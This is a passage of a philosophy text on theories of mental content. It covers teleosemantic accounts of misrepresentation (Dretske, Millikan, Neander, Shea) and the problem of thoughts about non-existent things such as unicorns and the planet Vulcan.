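| Usher's inequalities | Excluded, unless they trigger the concept as efficiently as dogs | Not excluded | Some not excluded | Not excluded |

Retinal images are a problem for all four theories, because a thinker's dog concept usually has a closer causal and statistical connection with the image of a dog than with the dog itself. Artiga and Sebastián suggest that the concept may still have the function of representing dogs. But they add that if its function can make it represent dogs even when its statistical connection with the image is stronger, it is not clear that statistical connections help to fix its content at all.

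## Misrepresentation as failure of function

Teleosemantics (from the Greek *telos*, an end or purpose) treats misrepresentation as a kind of malfunction. A heart's function is to pump blood, so it malfunctions if it stops pumping but not if it pumps silently, even though most hearts thump. On this view, a representation is of whatever it has the function of indicating or of guiding action towards. When a fox triggers the walker's concept of a dog, for example, the concept fails to perform its function.

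### Functions that nobody intended

When a faulty doorbell rings by itself, we still take the ring to mean that somebody has pushed the button, because a doorbell's function is to signal that. Feser (2010) uses this example to explain Fred Dretske's theory of content. But a doorbell gets its function from people's intentions, and a naturalistic theory needs functions that nobody intended.

Most teleosemanticists find them in the history of natural selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) quotes a definition from Karen Neander, which amounts to this. A part of type T has the function of doing F if and only if

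1. parts of type T did F in the organism's ancestors;
2. doing F helped those ancestors to survive and reproduce; and
3. this caused natural selection to favour the genes for T.

Ancestral hearts pumped blood and made noise, but only the pumping helped animals survive and reproduce, so pumping is the heart's function. Ruth Millikan stresses that a function defined this way depends on a thing's history, not on its present dispositions. A pineal gland too damaged to secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it. Some philosophers add that only recent selection counts, since a penguin's flippers are not for flying, although its ancestors' forelimbs were.

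These functions set a standard that a part can fail to meet, but they don't imply that anything ought to happen. That is why teleosemanticists think they can use functions to explain correctness without abandoning naturalism.

### Learning and when it ends

People can think about carburettors, which didn't exist while our ancestors were evolving, so a theory of content also needs functions that can arise within a lifetime. In 1988 Dretske proposed that learning supplies them. Suppose a rat has an internal state that occurs when a light is on, and it gets food if it presses a bar while the light is on. The food strengthens the link between the state and pressing the bar. The state now controls the bar-pressing because it indicated the light, so it has acquired the function of indicating the light. If a damaged nerve later produces the state when the light is off, the rat misrepresents the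 light as being on. Training might give functions to parts of an artificial network in a similar way.

Dretske had used learning differently in 1981. In his account, while a child is learning the concept of a dog, her parents correct her until only dogs trigger it. The causes that operate during this period fix the concept's content, so if a fox triggers it later, she has made a mistake. Jerry Fodor objected that learning has no clear end. People go on correcting one another all their lives, so no natural fact separates the uses that fix content from the uses that can be wrong. He also argued that choosing a date when learning ends would not help, because a fox walking past at dusk during the lessons would have triggered the concept too, so perhaps the child had learned to respond to dogs-or-foxes.

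Dretske's later proposal partly answers this. If functions depend on which encounters actually brought a reward, it matters less what a fox would have triggered. But it is still unclear when a function changes. Artiga (2012), in *Prinz's Theory of Conceptual Content*, imagines a man who forms a concept on seeing a caiman and then applies it to crocodiles for the rest of his life. His concept plausibly comes to be of crocodiles gradually. A teleosemanticist can accept this, just as a biologist can accept that flippers did not become organs for swimming on a particular day. But the teleosemanticist must then also accept that some of the man's uses in the middle years are neither clearly right nor clearly wrong.

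### Bacteria that follow magnets

Dretske was looking for "nature's way of making a mistake", one that did not depend on human purposes. He considered ocean bacteria that are harmed by oxygen. They contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, which is also downwards where they live, into mud without oxygen. If somebody holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. Whether this is misrepresentation depends on how we describe the function of the magnets. They have failed if their function is to indicate oxygen-free water, but they have worked perfectly if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field.

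Both descriptions fit the history, because the magnets helped the bacteria find oxygen-free mud by responding to the magnetic field. This is another form of the distality problem. Adding a second detector, for light, would not solve the problem, because the internal state could then have the function of indicating magnetic-north-or-dim-light. In 1986 Dretske therefore required that the creature be able to learn any number of new ways to detect the same thing, so that there would be no fixed list of nearer causes for the state to indicate.

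Slater argues in *Naturalizing Semantics* that this appeal to learning still does not show that misrepresentation is possible. Requiring learning also seems to rule out error in innate perceptual systems. In 1988 Dretske appears to have dropped learning as a condition on all content, which leaves him without an account of error in those systems.

Another difficulty is that Dretske still required a probability of 1, now given suitable background conditions, for one thing to indicate another. Natural selection does not require such reliability. Artiga (2014), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Teleosemantics*, describes the fine hairs on a cockroach's abdomen, which detect moving air. A strong enough gust makes certain neurons fire, and the cockroach runs. On most of these occasions there is probably no predator. But suppose that running lowers the cockroach's fitness by one unit, whereas staying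 near a predator lowers it by a thousand. If p is the probability that a predator is there, staying lowers fitness by 1,000p on average, so running is worthwhile whenever p is greater than one in a thousand. The neurons can therefore have been useful for warning of predators without ever indicating them in Dretske's sense. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, likewise concludes that Dretske's attempt to combine reliable correlation with function fails, though he thinks the failure suggests how to build a better theory.

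### The frog, the fly and the pellet

A frog flicks out its tongue at small dark things that move past it. In the wild these are often flies, but a frog will also snap at lead pellets. The table lists three common answers to what the signal from the frog's eyes represents, and shows when the frog would be mistaken under each. The last column describes a frog with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, because such frogs may snap at an experimenter's hand.

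| If the signal represents | A fly | A moving food pellet | A moving lead pellet | A hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small dark moving thing | Correct | Correct | Correct | Mistaken |
| Frog food | Correct | Correct | Mistaken | Mistaken |
| A fly | Correct | Mistaken | Mistaken | Mistaken |

Dretske's 1986 theory does not determine which of these answers is right if the frog was born with its detector and cannot learn new ways to find flies. The detector helped frogs find food by responding to small dark moving things, just as the magnets helped bacteria find mud by responding to the magnetic field.

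Fodor thought the problem was general. Suppose the flies in the frog's pond are the only small dark moving things there. Snapping at flies and snapping at small dark moving things would then have been equally good for frogs, so natural selection could not have favoured one over the other. We could describe the detector's function either way. But if its content depends on which description we choose, we have not naturalised content.

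### Millikan and what feeds the frog

Millikan looks at how an animal uses a signal. For her, a representation stands between a producer and a consumer, which evolution or learning has adapted to each other. When a beaver senses danger, it slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive. Diving helped their ancestors only when there was danger, so the splash means that there is danger at that place and time. Papineau, in *Teleosemantics*, applies the same idea to the alarm calls of monkeys. The monkeys respond to one call by running into trees, which helps them survive leopards, to another by looking up, which helps them survive eagles, and to a third by looking down, which helps them survive snakes. These responses determine which predator each call represents.

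In the frog, the visual system is the producer and the mechanism that controls the tongue is the consumer. The consumer's function is to feed the frog. The content of the signal is food, because that is what the signal had to correspond to on the occasions when snapping fed the frog's ancestors and so helped to preserve the mechanism. A small dark moving thing that was not food would not have helped, and neither would a retinal image. Fodor's perfect correlation doesn't change this, since snapping was useful because the target was nutritious, not because it was dark.

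Snapping also needed oxygen and gravity to help the frog, but the signal does not represent them. Millikan's defenders reply that a signal's content includes only conditions specific to it, and oxygen is present whether or not the frog sees anything. A fly that carries a disease is a harder case, because eating it would not have helped the frog, which raises the question of whether the signal means "uninfected food". Millikan answers that it could mean this only if the frog's eyes were sensitive to something that carried information about infection. This is reasonable, but it gives the signal's producer a larger role in fixing content than her account of the tongue suggested.

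Paul Pietroski invented creatures called kimu to show that Millikan's theory gives strange results. The kimu were colour-blind until a mutation produced an internal state that occurs when they see red. They enjoy this state, so they climb a hill every morning to look at the sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only for that reason. The theory implies that the state represents the absence of snorf, not red. Yet a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and it would happily walk over to a red flag planted among a crowd of snorf.

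Millikan accepts the result, pointing out that an animal must be able to represent things as nutritious although nobody can see nutritiousness. Carolyn Price adds that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than wanting to see red. But people climb hills to look at sunsets, and the red flag is good evidence that the kimu are looking for red.

### Neander and what the frog's eyes respond to

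Neander holds that the frog's signal represents a small dark moving thing. Her theory applies only to perception, and it relies on what she calls response functions. A visual system has the function of responding to red things, for example, if natural selection favoured it for going into a certain state when red things caused it to. That state then represents red. To exclude retinal images and reflected light, she adds a condition. Let C be the thing seen and P a nearer cause, such as the light it reflects. The state represents C and not P if

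1. natural selection favoured the system for producing the state in response to C; and
2. if selection also favoured it for producing the state in response to P, this was because responding to P was a means of responding to C, and not the other way round.

Neander argues that the frog's signal does not represent food. Nutritiousness never caused the frog's visual system to do anything, so natural selection could not have favoured the system for being sensitive to it. For the same reason, she holds that the kimu's state represents red and that no frog represents the absence of infection. She also thinks her answer suits the science of vision better, because scientists usually explain how an animal recognises useful things by first explaining how it represents their visible features.

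On Neander's view, a healthy frog that snaps at a lead pellet has not misperceived anything. Error is still possible, contrary to what some early writers on the frog thought, because the damaged frog that snaps at a hand has misperceived it. A more serious limitation is that some thoughts are about things that cannot cause them, such as tomorrow. Neander does not claim that her theory covers these thoughts, so another theory would have to explain how they get their content.

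Manolo Martínez argues that the signal means "fly". He looks for the natural kind that explains why being small, dark and moving so often goes with being nutritious. Nicholas Agar combines the properties, so that the signal means "small dark moving food". Both proposals respond to a problem that would remain even without Fodor's perfect correlation, which is that natural selection favours a trait for a series of effects. For example, a change in an antelope's blood might let it absorb more oxygen, climb higher, reach better grass and so live longer. Similarly, the frog's detector responded to something dark, directed the tongue and fed the frog. Millikan and Neander each have a principled way to choose part of this series, but they choose different parts.

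### Shea on functions and the means of performing them

In Nicholas Shea's theory, content depends on what a system achieves and how. The system must produce some outcome robustly, that is, in response to a range of inputs and in a range of conditions. Natural selection, learning or the outcome's contribution to the system's own survival must also have stabilised the outcome, so that producing it is a function. Shea also allows functions that come from design. Finally, the system's internal states must stand in some relation to its surroundings that it can use to produce the outcome.

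One such relation is correlation. A signal may correlate with many things, and Shea picks out the correlation that most directly explains how the system performs its function. For the frog, this seems to be the correlation with food, because the signal's correlation with small dark things helps to keep frogs alive only because those things tend to be food.

The other main relation is structural correspondence, in which relations among internal states match relations among things outside. For example, suppose a rat's place cells A, B and C fire in three neighbouring parts of a maze, and each has come to activate the next. A resting rat can then activate the cells in sequence to compare routes before it moves. If someone has since blocked the passage between the places where B and C fire, the link between those cells misrepresents the maze. Correspondence alone is too easy to find, because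 we can match any three cells with any three places. Shea therefore requires that the relation among the cells affect what the system does next. The rat's route depends on how readily one cell activates another, but may not depend on how far apart the cells are in its brain.

Shea's conditions are easy to meet. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes does not produce this outcome robustly, but if it also closes them when the light changes, it does so to a minimal degree. Tyler Burge objects that theories like Shea's attribute representations to plants and bacteria, whose behaviour we can explain without them. Shea replies that content is useful wherever it helps to explain success and failure, as it did for the man who missed his train. Other teleosemanticists prefer a stricter test. Peter Schulte would require a perceptual system to track a constant property while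 the stimulus varies, as we do when we see that a person walking away is not shrinking.

### Egan's gloss

Frances Egan's claim that theorists choose what the frog's signal represents to suit their purposes is part of a broader, deflationary view of content. On this view, a computational theory describes a mechanism by the mathematical function it computes. One stage of vision, for example, compares the brightness of neighbouring points in an image. If we connected the same mechanism to a microphone, it would compute the same function but no longer help anyone see where objects end. When scientists say that the mechanism represents edges, they add what Egan calls a gloss, which connects the computation with the ability they want to explain.

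Realists about content reply that a scientist's purposes determine which question she asks, but not its answer. A scientist studying the frog's eye may ask what the eye has the function of responding to, while one studying its feeding may ask what its tongue has the function of catching. The answers to both questions could be facts about frogs. Shea adds that the functions and correlations that explain a frog's success existed before anyone had a theory of them. Egan can accept those facts and still doubt that calling them content adds to the explanation.

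Her view is more persuasive about the frog than about people. A gloss is something a theorist thinks or writes, so glosses cannot explain where all thoughts get their content. Karl Bergman takes a middle position. He thinks the content of the frog's signal is indeterminate, but only in the mild way that vague words are, and that there are good reasons to expect human beliefs to be more definite.

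### Swampman

Swampman, the chance duplicate of a human being, is a problem for teleosemantics as well as for Prinz. In Donald Davidson's original 1987 version, he is a duplicate of Davidson, and he would go home, greet Davidson's friends and talk with them. But natural selection did not produce him and he has never learned anything, so on the usual definition none of his parts has a function. Teleosemantics therefore implies that he has no thoughts about those people or anything else.

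Millikan and Neander accept this result and try to explain why it seems wrong. In real life, nothing as intricate as an eye comes about by accident, so we naturally take Swampman's eyes to be for seeing. They also compare thought with water. People in 1700 could have imagined water that was not H2O, even though such water is impossible if Putnam is right. Similarly, we may be able to imagine that Swampman has thoughts even though this is impossible. This reply works only if we already have good reason to think that thought consists in a history of selection.

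David Papineau used to grant that Swampman might have thoughts. He argued that teleosemantics identifies what thoughts are in the actual world, where there are no Swampmen. Schulte objects that a theory cannot reduce content to functions while allowing content without them. Other philosophers change the definition of a function. Bence Nanay holds, roughly, that a part has the function of doing something if doing it would help the organism survive and reproduce. Swampman's parts would then have functions immediately, though critics have attacked this definition on other grounds. On Shea's theory, Swampman would begin to acquire functions once the effects of his internal states had helped him stay alive.

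Consciousness makes the Swampman case harder for teleosemantics. If Swampman's brain is exactly like Davidson's, many people would expect him to have the same sensations. If he has a sensation of red, it seems to him that something is red, and that already looks like a state with content. Dretske denied that being physically alike guarantees having the same sensations. Neander and Papineau deny that a conscious sensation must represent anything. Either reply saves teleosemantics, but each relies on a controversial view of consciousness.

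### Being wrong in the same way every time

Swampman would have states that seem to have content but have no functions. A different problem is that some states work well but may always be wrong. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, asks us to suppose that nothing is really coloured. Ripe tomatoes would reflect light in a certain way but lack the simple property of redness they appear to have. Every experience of something as red would be mistaken, but we would make the same mistake about the same things each time. These experiences would still be useful, because a driver could find her car by looking for the one that appeared red.

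Under the definition in *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation* (Mendelovici, 2016), a representation R reliably misrepresents a property P if R represents P, the thinker is wrong every time she uses R to attribute P to something, and these uses reliably occur in the same kind of situation. Mendelovici's original definition required only that most or all of the relevant objects lack P. Artiga pointed out that the cockroach's false alarms would satisfy the original definition, and teleosemantics can easily account for false alarms.

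Teleosemantics can allow some cases that meet the stricter definition. If flies became extinct and a toad's signal meant "fly", every toad that snapped at a pellet would be wrong. But if pellets kept toads alive for enough generations, natural selection would give the signal a new function and it would come to represent pellets. Teleosemantics can't allow the colour case. If our ancestors' experiences of red never occurred in response to redness, but helped them because they occurred in response to a way of reflecting light, teleosemantics implies that the experiences represent that way of reflecting light and are therefore correct. Mendelovici makes a similar argument against Fodor's theory.

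She gives two reasons why a theory of content should not exclude such cases. One is that they may explain how people behave. Someone can find a dictionary in a dark room by how heavy it feels, yet wrongly infer that it would be as hard to lift on the moon. A three-kilogram dictionary weighs about 29 newtons on earth and 5 on the moon. Perhaps we experience heaviness as an intrinsic property, one that a thing has regardless of its surroundings, but are responding to a relation between the thing and the earth. This would explain both why we can recognise the dictionary by its heaviness and why we are wrong about the moon.

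The other reason is that teleosemantics seems to make it too easy to prove that colours exist.

1. We have experiences that represent redness.
2. Some of them occur in the same sort of conditions as those in which such experiences helped our ancestors.
3. If teleosemantics is true, any property that we represent in such conditions has had instances.
4. So if teleosemantics is true, there have been red things.

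To find out whether anything is red, Mendelovici says, we should examine the surfaces of objects, not our experiences and their usefulness.

Artiga agrees that teleosemantics excludes stable cases of this kind, but he thinks this only restates the theory. If a representation is of whatever explains its selection, nothing else can be its content. He also defends inferring what has existed from what we represent, and says that scientists reason this way. Some researchers suggest that evolution gave mammals a fear of spiders. Critics reply that only about 0.1% of the 35,000 kinds of spider are poisonous, which may be too few to have made the fear useful. Both sides assume that an evolved fear of dangerous spiders requires enough dangerous spiders in the past. Artiga also denies that just having an experience of red can tell us which property it represents. If scientists found that colour experiences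 had never tracked anything, he would conclude that they are not representations and so cannot be mistaken. He admits this is not an attractive view.

Mendelovici answers that a consequence can be unacceptable however directly it follows from a theory. Suppose somebody proposes that a person imagines something if and only if it is true. It follows directly that whatever a person imagines is true, which is a good reason to reject the proposal. She is right, but her point doesn't show that teleosemantics gives the wrong content to experiences of red. To show that, we need independent evidence that these experiences represent a simple property and not a way of reflecting light. Mendelovici thinks that introspection, behaviour and neuroscience could supply this evidence.

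The example of heaviness does not yet provide such evidence, because the feeling of heaviness may correctly represent how hard the dictionary is to lift here, and the mistake may lie in a belief that it is equally hard to lift everywhere. That would be a mistake in our conception of heaviness, like the belief that tomatoes are vegetables. Mendelovici also limits her argument to representations that get their content directly from what they track. A teleosemanticist can therefore allow that a concept of intrinsic heaviness is always wrong, provided it gets its content from simpler concepts, such as those of effort and of a property that never changes. This reply is harder to give for the experience of red, which does not seem to have simpler parts.

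## Concepts of things that do not exist

The concept of a unicorn is true of nothing, and so is the concept of intrinsic heaviness if nothing is intrinsically heavy. There are no unicorns for anyone to be connected with, yet a thought about something seems to connect the thinker with that thing. The difficulty comes from three claims.

1. Some thoughts are about unicorns.
2. For a thought to be about something is for it to stand in a relation to that thing.
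3. A relation can hold only between things that exist.

Three plausible claims together imply that unicorns exist. The first is that people can think about unicorns, as a child who draws one surely does. The second is that thinking about something is a relation to it, which causal theories assume when they explain thoughts about dogs by a connection with dogs. The third is that a relation can hold only between things that exist. This is true of ordinary relations, since if Cleopatra kissed Caesar, Caesar existed.

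Alexius Meinong denied that relations hold only between things that exist, Mark Sainsbury denies that aboutness is a relation, and Bertrand Russell denied, in effect, that any thought is about unicorns. One can also keep all three claims by saying that what we call thoughts about unicorns are about something that does exist, such as an idea or an abstract object.

### Brentano and Meinong

Brentano wrote in 1874 that every mental state contains an object, and he called this the object's "intentional inexistence". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers still debate whether he meant that the object exists in the mind or that it does not exist. If the object exists in the mind, thinking can be a relation to something that exists. But that would mean Ponce de León already had the Fountain of Youth when he went looking for it, because he had thought of it. By 1911 Brentano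 doubted that thinking was a relation, and he suggested calling it "quasi-relational".

Meinong, a follower of Brentano, thought that being about something is a real relation and that every thought has an object, whether or not the object exists. He seems to have held that for any group of properties there is an object that has them. On this view, there is a golden mountain, which is golden and a mountain but does not exist. The view also explains how "Pegasus does not exist" can be true. The name stands for a winged horse, and the sentence is true because that horse does not exist.

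Philosophers ridiculed Meinong's theory for years because they thought it gave the golden mountain a weak sort of existence. The article *Russell's "horrible travesty" of Meinong* calls this reading a radical misunderstanding, since Meinong did not think all objects have being.

Russell had held a similar view in 1903, but in *On Denoting* (1905) he objected that Meinong's objects break the law of contradiction. The round square would be round, but also square and therefore not round. A related problem arises if existence can be one of an object's defining properties. The existent golden mountain would then have to exist, but no golden mountain exists.

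Terence Parsons repaired the theory in 1980 by distinguishing two kinds of property. "Nuclear" properties, such as being golden, help determine which object we are talking about, while "extranuclear" ones, such as existing or being thought about, do not. Adding "existent" to a description therefore does not make the described object exist.

Meinong's student Ernst Mally had suggested a different repair, which Edward Zalta developed. A gold ring exemplifies the property of being golden, meaning that it has the property in the ordinary way. The golden mountain only "encodes" that property, as a wanted notice might specify a scar without having one. The round square encodes roundness and squareness but exemplifies neither, so there is no contradiction. Zalta treats the golden mountain and the round square as abstract objects, which may well exist, so he can accept that relations hold only between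 things that exist.

Zalta could say that Ponce de León's search would have succeeded only if something exemplified the properties that the abstract object encodes. That seems a good answer to the objection that Ponce de León wanted water and no abstract object would have satisfied him. But neither repair explains what connects a thinker with one abstract or non-existent object rather than another. A philosopher who wants to naturalise content would still have to explain this, and such an object cannot cause a thought.

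### Characters that somebody invented

Some philosophers, including Peter van Inwagen and Amie Thomasson, hold that fictional characters exist. Thomasson argues that Sherlock Holmes is an abstract artefact, which Arthur Conan Doyle created much as he created the stories. On this view, a reader who thinks about Holmes is thinking about something real, although it did not live in Baker Street as the stories say Holmes did.

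This account works less well for the planet Vulcan, because the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier, who proposed it in the nineteenth century, was trying to describe the solar system, not to make up a character. Moltmann, in *Nonexistent Objects and their Semantic and Ontological Dependence on Referential Acts*, therefore distinguishes fictional characters, which exist, from what she calls intentional objects, which do not. An intentional object arises when somebody tries and fails to refer to something, or only pretends to refer. Tolstoy's novel produced both the fictional character Anna Karenina, which exists, and an intentional object, the woman described in the novel, who does not.

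Moltmann's evidence is linguistic. "There is a house that does not exist" sounds wrong, but "There is a house John described that does not exist" sounds acceptable. She concludes that we can speak of non-existent objects only when we mention, or at least have in mind, an act such as describing or imagining, because the objects depend on those acts. She also argues that we cannot do without such objects. If the castle John is imagining is small, something must be small, and that thing cannot be the property of being a castle, because properties have no size.

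A sceptic could reply that this is only a convenient way to report what John imagines. The more serious difficulty for a theory of content is that, if Le Verrier's failed attempt to refer to Vulcan produced the intentional object, the attempt must already have had some content. The object therefore cannot explain what made the attempt an attempt to refer to Vulcan.

### Representation without a relation

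Sainsbury, in *Representing Unicorns*, sets out the puzzle as an argument that leads to a contradiction. Slightly shortened, it runs as follows.

1. We are thinking about unicorns.
2. So there is something we are thinking about.
3. There are no unicorns.
4. So there are no unicorns that we are thinking about.
5. So there is nothing we are thinking about.

Steps 2 and 5 cannot both be true. Sainsbury accepts step 2 but denies that step 5 follows from step 4. In his view, "something" works in an unusual way in step 2. It reflects our use of a representation, although the representation is not what we are thinking about. Similarly, if John and Peter each want a wife, there is something they both want, namely a wife, but it does not follow that they want to marry the same woman.

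He compares thoughts with paintings. When a painter paints an imaginary landscape, there is no landscape that the painting depicts, not even one of a special kind. So even if a representation represents something, we cannot infer that there is a thing it represents.

Sainsbury thinks an account of meaning should leave out the relations that some representations, such as the name "London", have to real things. The people who hunted witches and the people who now deny that witches existed must mean the same thing by "witch", or they would not be disagreeing. We also understand the name "Homer" without knowing whether one man wrote the poems.

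Nelson Goodman had similarly proposed in 1949 that we read "picture of a unicorn" as "unicorn-picture", a single expression for a kind of picture. A unicorn-picture doesn't require a unicorn, just as a landscape painting doesn't require a real landscape. In the same way, we could say that the child is having a unicorn-thought.

Tim Crane also denies that aboutness is a real relation, although he uses the phrase "intentional object" for whatever a thought is about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonexistent Objects* (2006), he accepts a logic in which a name that stands for nothing can still be meaningful and appear in true sentences. He says that the whole world makes "Pegasus does not exist" true, because it contains no Pegasus. It is harder to say what makes "Pegasus is a flying horse" true, since the absence of Pegasus cannot. The obvious candidate is the myth,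 but then the sentence is true only in a special sense.

Georges Rey uses the term "intentional inexistents" for things that are represented but do not exist. According to *What are Linguistic Representations?* (Adger, 2021), Rey includes unicorns, Zeus, noun phrases and phonemes, the basic units of speech sound. Rey argues that the brain represents speech as made of phonemes even though they are not in the sound waves that reach the ear. If he is right, empty representations are common in everyday perception as well as in mythology.

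Adger replies that linguists use "representation" to mean a structure in the mind, not something about anything else. On his view, a noun phrase is such a structure, and it exists. But he does not extend this to our representation of Zeus, so even if he is right about language, he does not solve the puzzle about unicorns.

### Russell's analysis

Russell's solution begins with the phrase "the present King of France". France has no king, yet "The present King of France is bald" makes sense. Russell analysed it as saying that exactly one thing is now King of France and that this thing is bald. With K for "is now King of France" and B for "is bald", it becomes

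∃x[Kx & ∀y(Ky → y = x) & Bx],

which says that there is an x that is King of France, that anything which is King of France is x, and that x is bald. The sentence is false, because no x satisfies the first condition. No part of the formula stands for a king.

The analysis also shows why "The present King of France is not bald" is ambiguous. The sentence is false if it means that exactly one thing is King of France and that thing is not bald, but true if it means only that "The present King of France is bald" is not true. The second reading is true even though the King of France is on neither the list of bald things nor the list of things that are not bald.

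Russell treated most names as abbreviated descriptions. If "Vulcan" is short for "the planet between Mercury and the sun", then "Vulcan does not exist" means that it is false that exactly one planet lies between Mercury and the sun. In *My Philosophical Development*, Russell explains that a true name must name something but a description need not, and that Meinong overlooked this difference.

General statements about unicorns don't require unicorns to exist either. Russell analysed "All men are mortal" as meaning that if anything is human, it is mortal. By the same method, "All unicorns are white" means that if anything is a unicorn, it is white. This is true because nothing is a unicorn, but "All unicorns are black" is true for the same reason. Someone who knows the stories would accept only that unicorns are white, so Russell needs another analysis for statements about the contents of a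 story.

Russell's analysis also makes some true sentences false. One example is "The ancient Greeks worshipped Zeus". If "Zeus" is short for "the god who rules Olympus", his analysis implies that exactly one god rules Olympus and that the Greeks worshipped him, which is false because there is no such god. "The Greeks believed that Zeus ruled Olympus" avoids this problem because the description can go inside the clause that reports what they believed. But "worshipped" is not followed by a clause, so the description can't go inside one.

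Kripke's Gödel case suggests that names are not abbreviated descriptions. W. V. Quine avoided having to find a description for each name by turning the name into a verb, so that "Pegasus does not exist" becomes "Nothing pegasizes". But the verb then needs explaining, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

### Neptune and Vulcan

In the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus was not moving quite as Newton's theory predicted. Le Verrier calculated that the pull of an unseen planet could explain the difference, and worked out where the planet should be. In September 1846 Johann Galle, observing from Berlin, found Neptune within about a degree of the predicted position.

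Le Verrier later used the same method on Mercury. The point where Mercury comes closest to the sun moves slowly round the sun, and the pull of the known planets left a small part of this movement unexplained. The unexplained part is 43 seconds of arc per century by the modern figure, or about a fortieth of the width of the full moon. Le Verrier proposed that undiscovered matter inside Mercury's orbit caused it. After an amateur astronomer reported seeing a small dark body cross the sun, Le Verrier accepted the body as a planet, Vulcan. Others looked for Vulcan for decades, but in 1915 Einstein explained the extra movement without assuming that the planet existed.

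Le Verrier hypothesized two planets, Neptune and Vulcan, in the same way. Each time he started from an irregular orbit, assumed that Newton was right and calculated what could be causing the irregularity. Only Neptune exists, but he would not have learned this by introspection. Sainsbury takes this sort of case to show that the meaning of a name does not depend on whether it has a bearer. Le Verrier understood "Vulcan" just as well as "Neptune", and astronomers who now deny that Vulcan exists understand it too.

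A causal theorist could resist this conclusion by saying that a Neptune-thought is a relation to a planet and a Vulcan-thought is something else that merely seems similar. On Burge's view, the thoughts of Putnam's Oscars have different contents, although the Oscars cannot tell from the inside that they are thinking about different liquids. Some philosophers of perception similarly hold that seeing an oasis and seeming to see one in a mirage are different kinds of state, although a traveller may be unable to tell them apart. But the causal theorist must still explain what the Vulcan-thought is, and why it led Le Verrier to reason and act in the same way as his Neptune-thought had.

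### What a causal theorist can say about unicorns

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several ways a causal theorist might explain empty concepts. One is to appeal to laws instead of actual causes. There could be a law that unicorns cause tokens of the unicorn concept even if there are no unicorns, just as a law about what happens at a certain temperature could be true even if nothing ever reached that temperature.

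This option does not help with Vulcan, because laws connect properties, and Vulcan was supposed to be a particular planet. It also has trouble with unicorns. Pictures and stories actually trigger the concept, and they would still do so even if real unicorns would look quite different and go unrecognised. So it is hard to see why the supposed law about unicorns is more basic than the connection with pictures, as Fodor's theory of asymmetric dependence requires.

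Another option is to build the concept from simpler ones. The concept of a unicorn might consist of the concepts of a horse, a horn and how the horn is attached. Horses and horns exist, so a causal theory could explain the contents of those parts. The concept of Vulcan could likewise be built from the concepts of a planet, Mercury, the sun and being between two things. Teleosemanticists can take the same approach, since they cannot explain the concept of a unicorn by claiming that the presence of unicorns helped our ancestors.

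This is in effect Russell's analysis with a causal theory of the basic terms. It works well for Le Verrier, who knew exactly what Vulcan was supposed to do, but less well for people who know very little. Suppose a woman has heard only that wyverns and basilisks are reptiles in old legends. Like Putnam with elms and beeches, she has two separate concepts, but they would be identical if we built them from what she knows. We could add "the reptile that people call a basilisk" to one of them, but then its content depends on how other people use a word, and we have to explain what their concept is of.

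Finally, a causal theorist can say that the theory gives only sufficient conditions for content, so empty concepts may get their content in another way. Such an exception is reasonable for the concept of addition, since addition is abstract and cannot cause anything. But unicorns would be ordinary physical animals if they existed, so an exception for the concept of a unicorn looks ad hoc. It also leaves open what gives that concept its content.

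### Kripke on whether there could have been unicorns

In *Naming and Necessity*, lectures he gave in 1970, Saul Kripke argued against the common view that unicorns, though they do not exist, might have existed.

1. "Unicorn" is supposed to name a species, as "tiger" does.
2. An animal's inner nature, not its appearance, makes it a member of a species. A reptile that looked just like a tiger would not be a tiger.
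3. The stories say what unicorns look like but not what inner nature they have.
4. So nothing determines which possible animals would have been unicorns.

Kripke held that we cannot correctly describe any possible situation as one in which there are unicorns. Some mammals might look like the unicorns in the stories in one possible world, and some reptiles might in another, and he saw no reason to call either group the unicorns. He also held that digging up skeletons of one-horned horses would not by itself prove that unicorns had existed. We would also need evidence that the stories came from those animals.

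"Unicorn" may not be supposed to name a species in this strict sense. It may mean any horse-like animal with a single horn, in which case both the mammals and the reptiles would be unicorns. Putnam's treatment of "water" is compatible with this view, because he allowed that a term may apply to things by their superficial features if its samples share no hidden nature. The term "unicorn" has no samples at all, so the storytellers may never have intended anything stricter. The question is hard to settle because they had no reason to consider it.

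If Kripke is right, though, the concept of a unicorn is harder for the causal theorist to explain. If there is no definite property of being a unicorn, no law can connect that property with the concept. And if the concept consists of the concepts of a horse and a horn, it would be true of a horse born with a horn, whereas Kripke would say that such an animal need not be a unicorn.

### Unicorns and centaurs

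A theory of empty concepts should distinguish the concept of a unicorn from the concept of a centaur. It should also allow for two people thinking of the same non-existent thing, as the astronomers who searched for the planet Vulcan seem to have done. The table shows how each position accounts for these two cases.

| Position | How it answers the three claims | What makes unicorn-thoughts differ from centaur-thoughts | When two people think of the same non-existent thing |
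|---|---|---|---|
| Meinong and Parsons | Relations do not need existing terms | They have different non-existent objects | When their thoughts have the same object, which depends on its properties |
| Zalta | The thought is related to an abstract object | The objects encode different properties | When their thoughts have the same abstract object |
| Moltmann | Relations do not need existing terms | Different acts of reference produce the objects | When their acts of reference are coordinated |
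| Sainsbury and Goodman | Aboutness is not a relation | They use different kinds of representation | Needs a further account |
| Russell | The thought is not strictly about unicorns | They contain different descriptions | When they use the same description |
| Building from simpler concepts | The thought is related only to what its parts are about | They have different parts | When their concepts have the same parts |

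The concepts of a unicorn and a centaur have the same extension, since neither is true of anything. Their intensions differ if there could have been unicorns and centaurs. But Sainsbury points out that Kripke's argument that there could not have been unicorns would, if it is sound, apply to centaurs too. Neither concept would then be true of anything in any possible world, so their intensions would also be the same.

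Goodman's hyphenated terms, such as "unicorn-picture", offer a way to distinguish the concepts of unicorn and centaur without appealing to other possible worlds. The set of unicorns is the same as the set of centaurs, since both are empty, but the set of unicorn-pictures differs from the set of centaur-pictures, and both of those have members. Goodman used differences of this kind to explain how two words can differ in meaning although they are true of the same things. However, we sort the pictures by what they represent, so sorting thoughts in the same way would assume what a theory of content has to explain.

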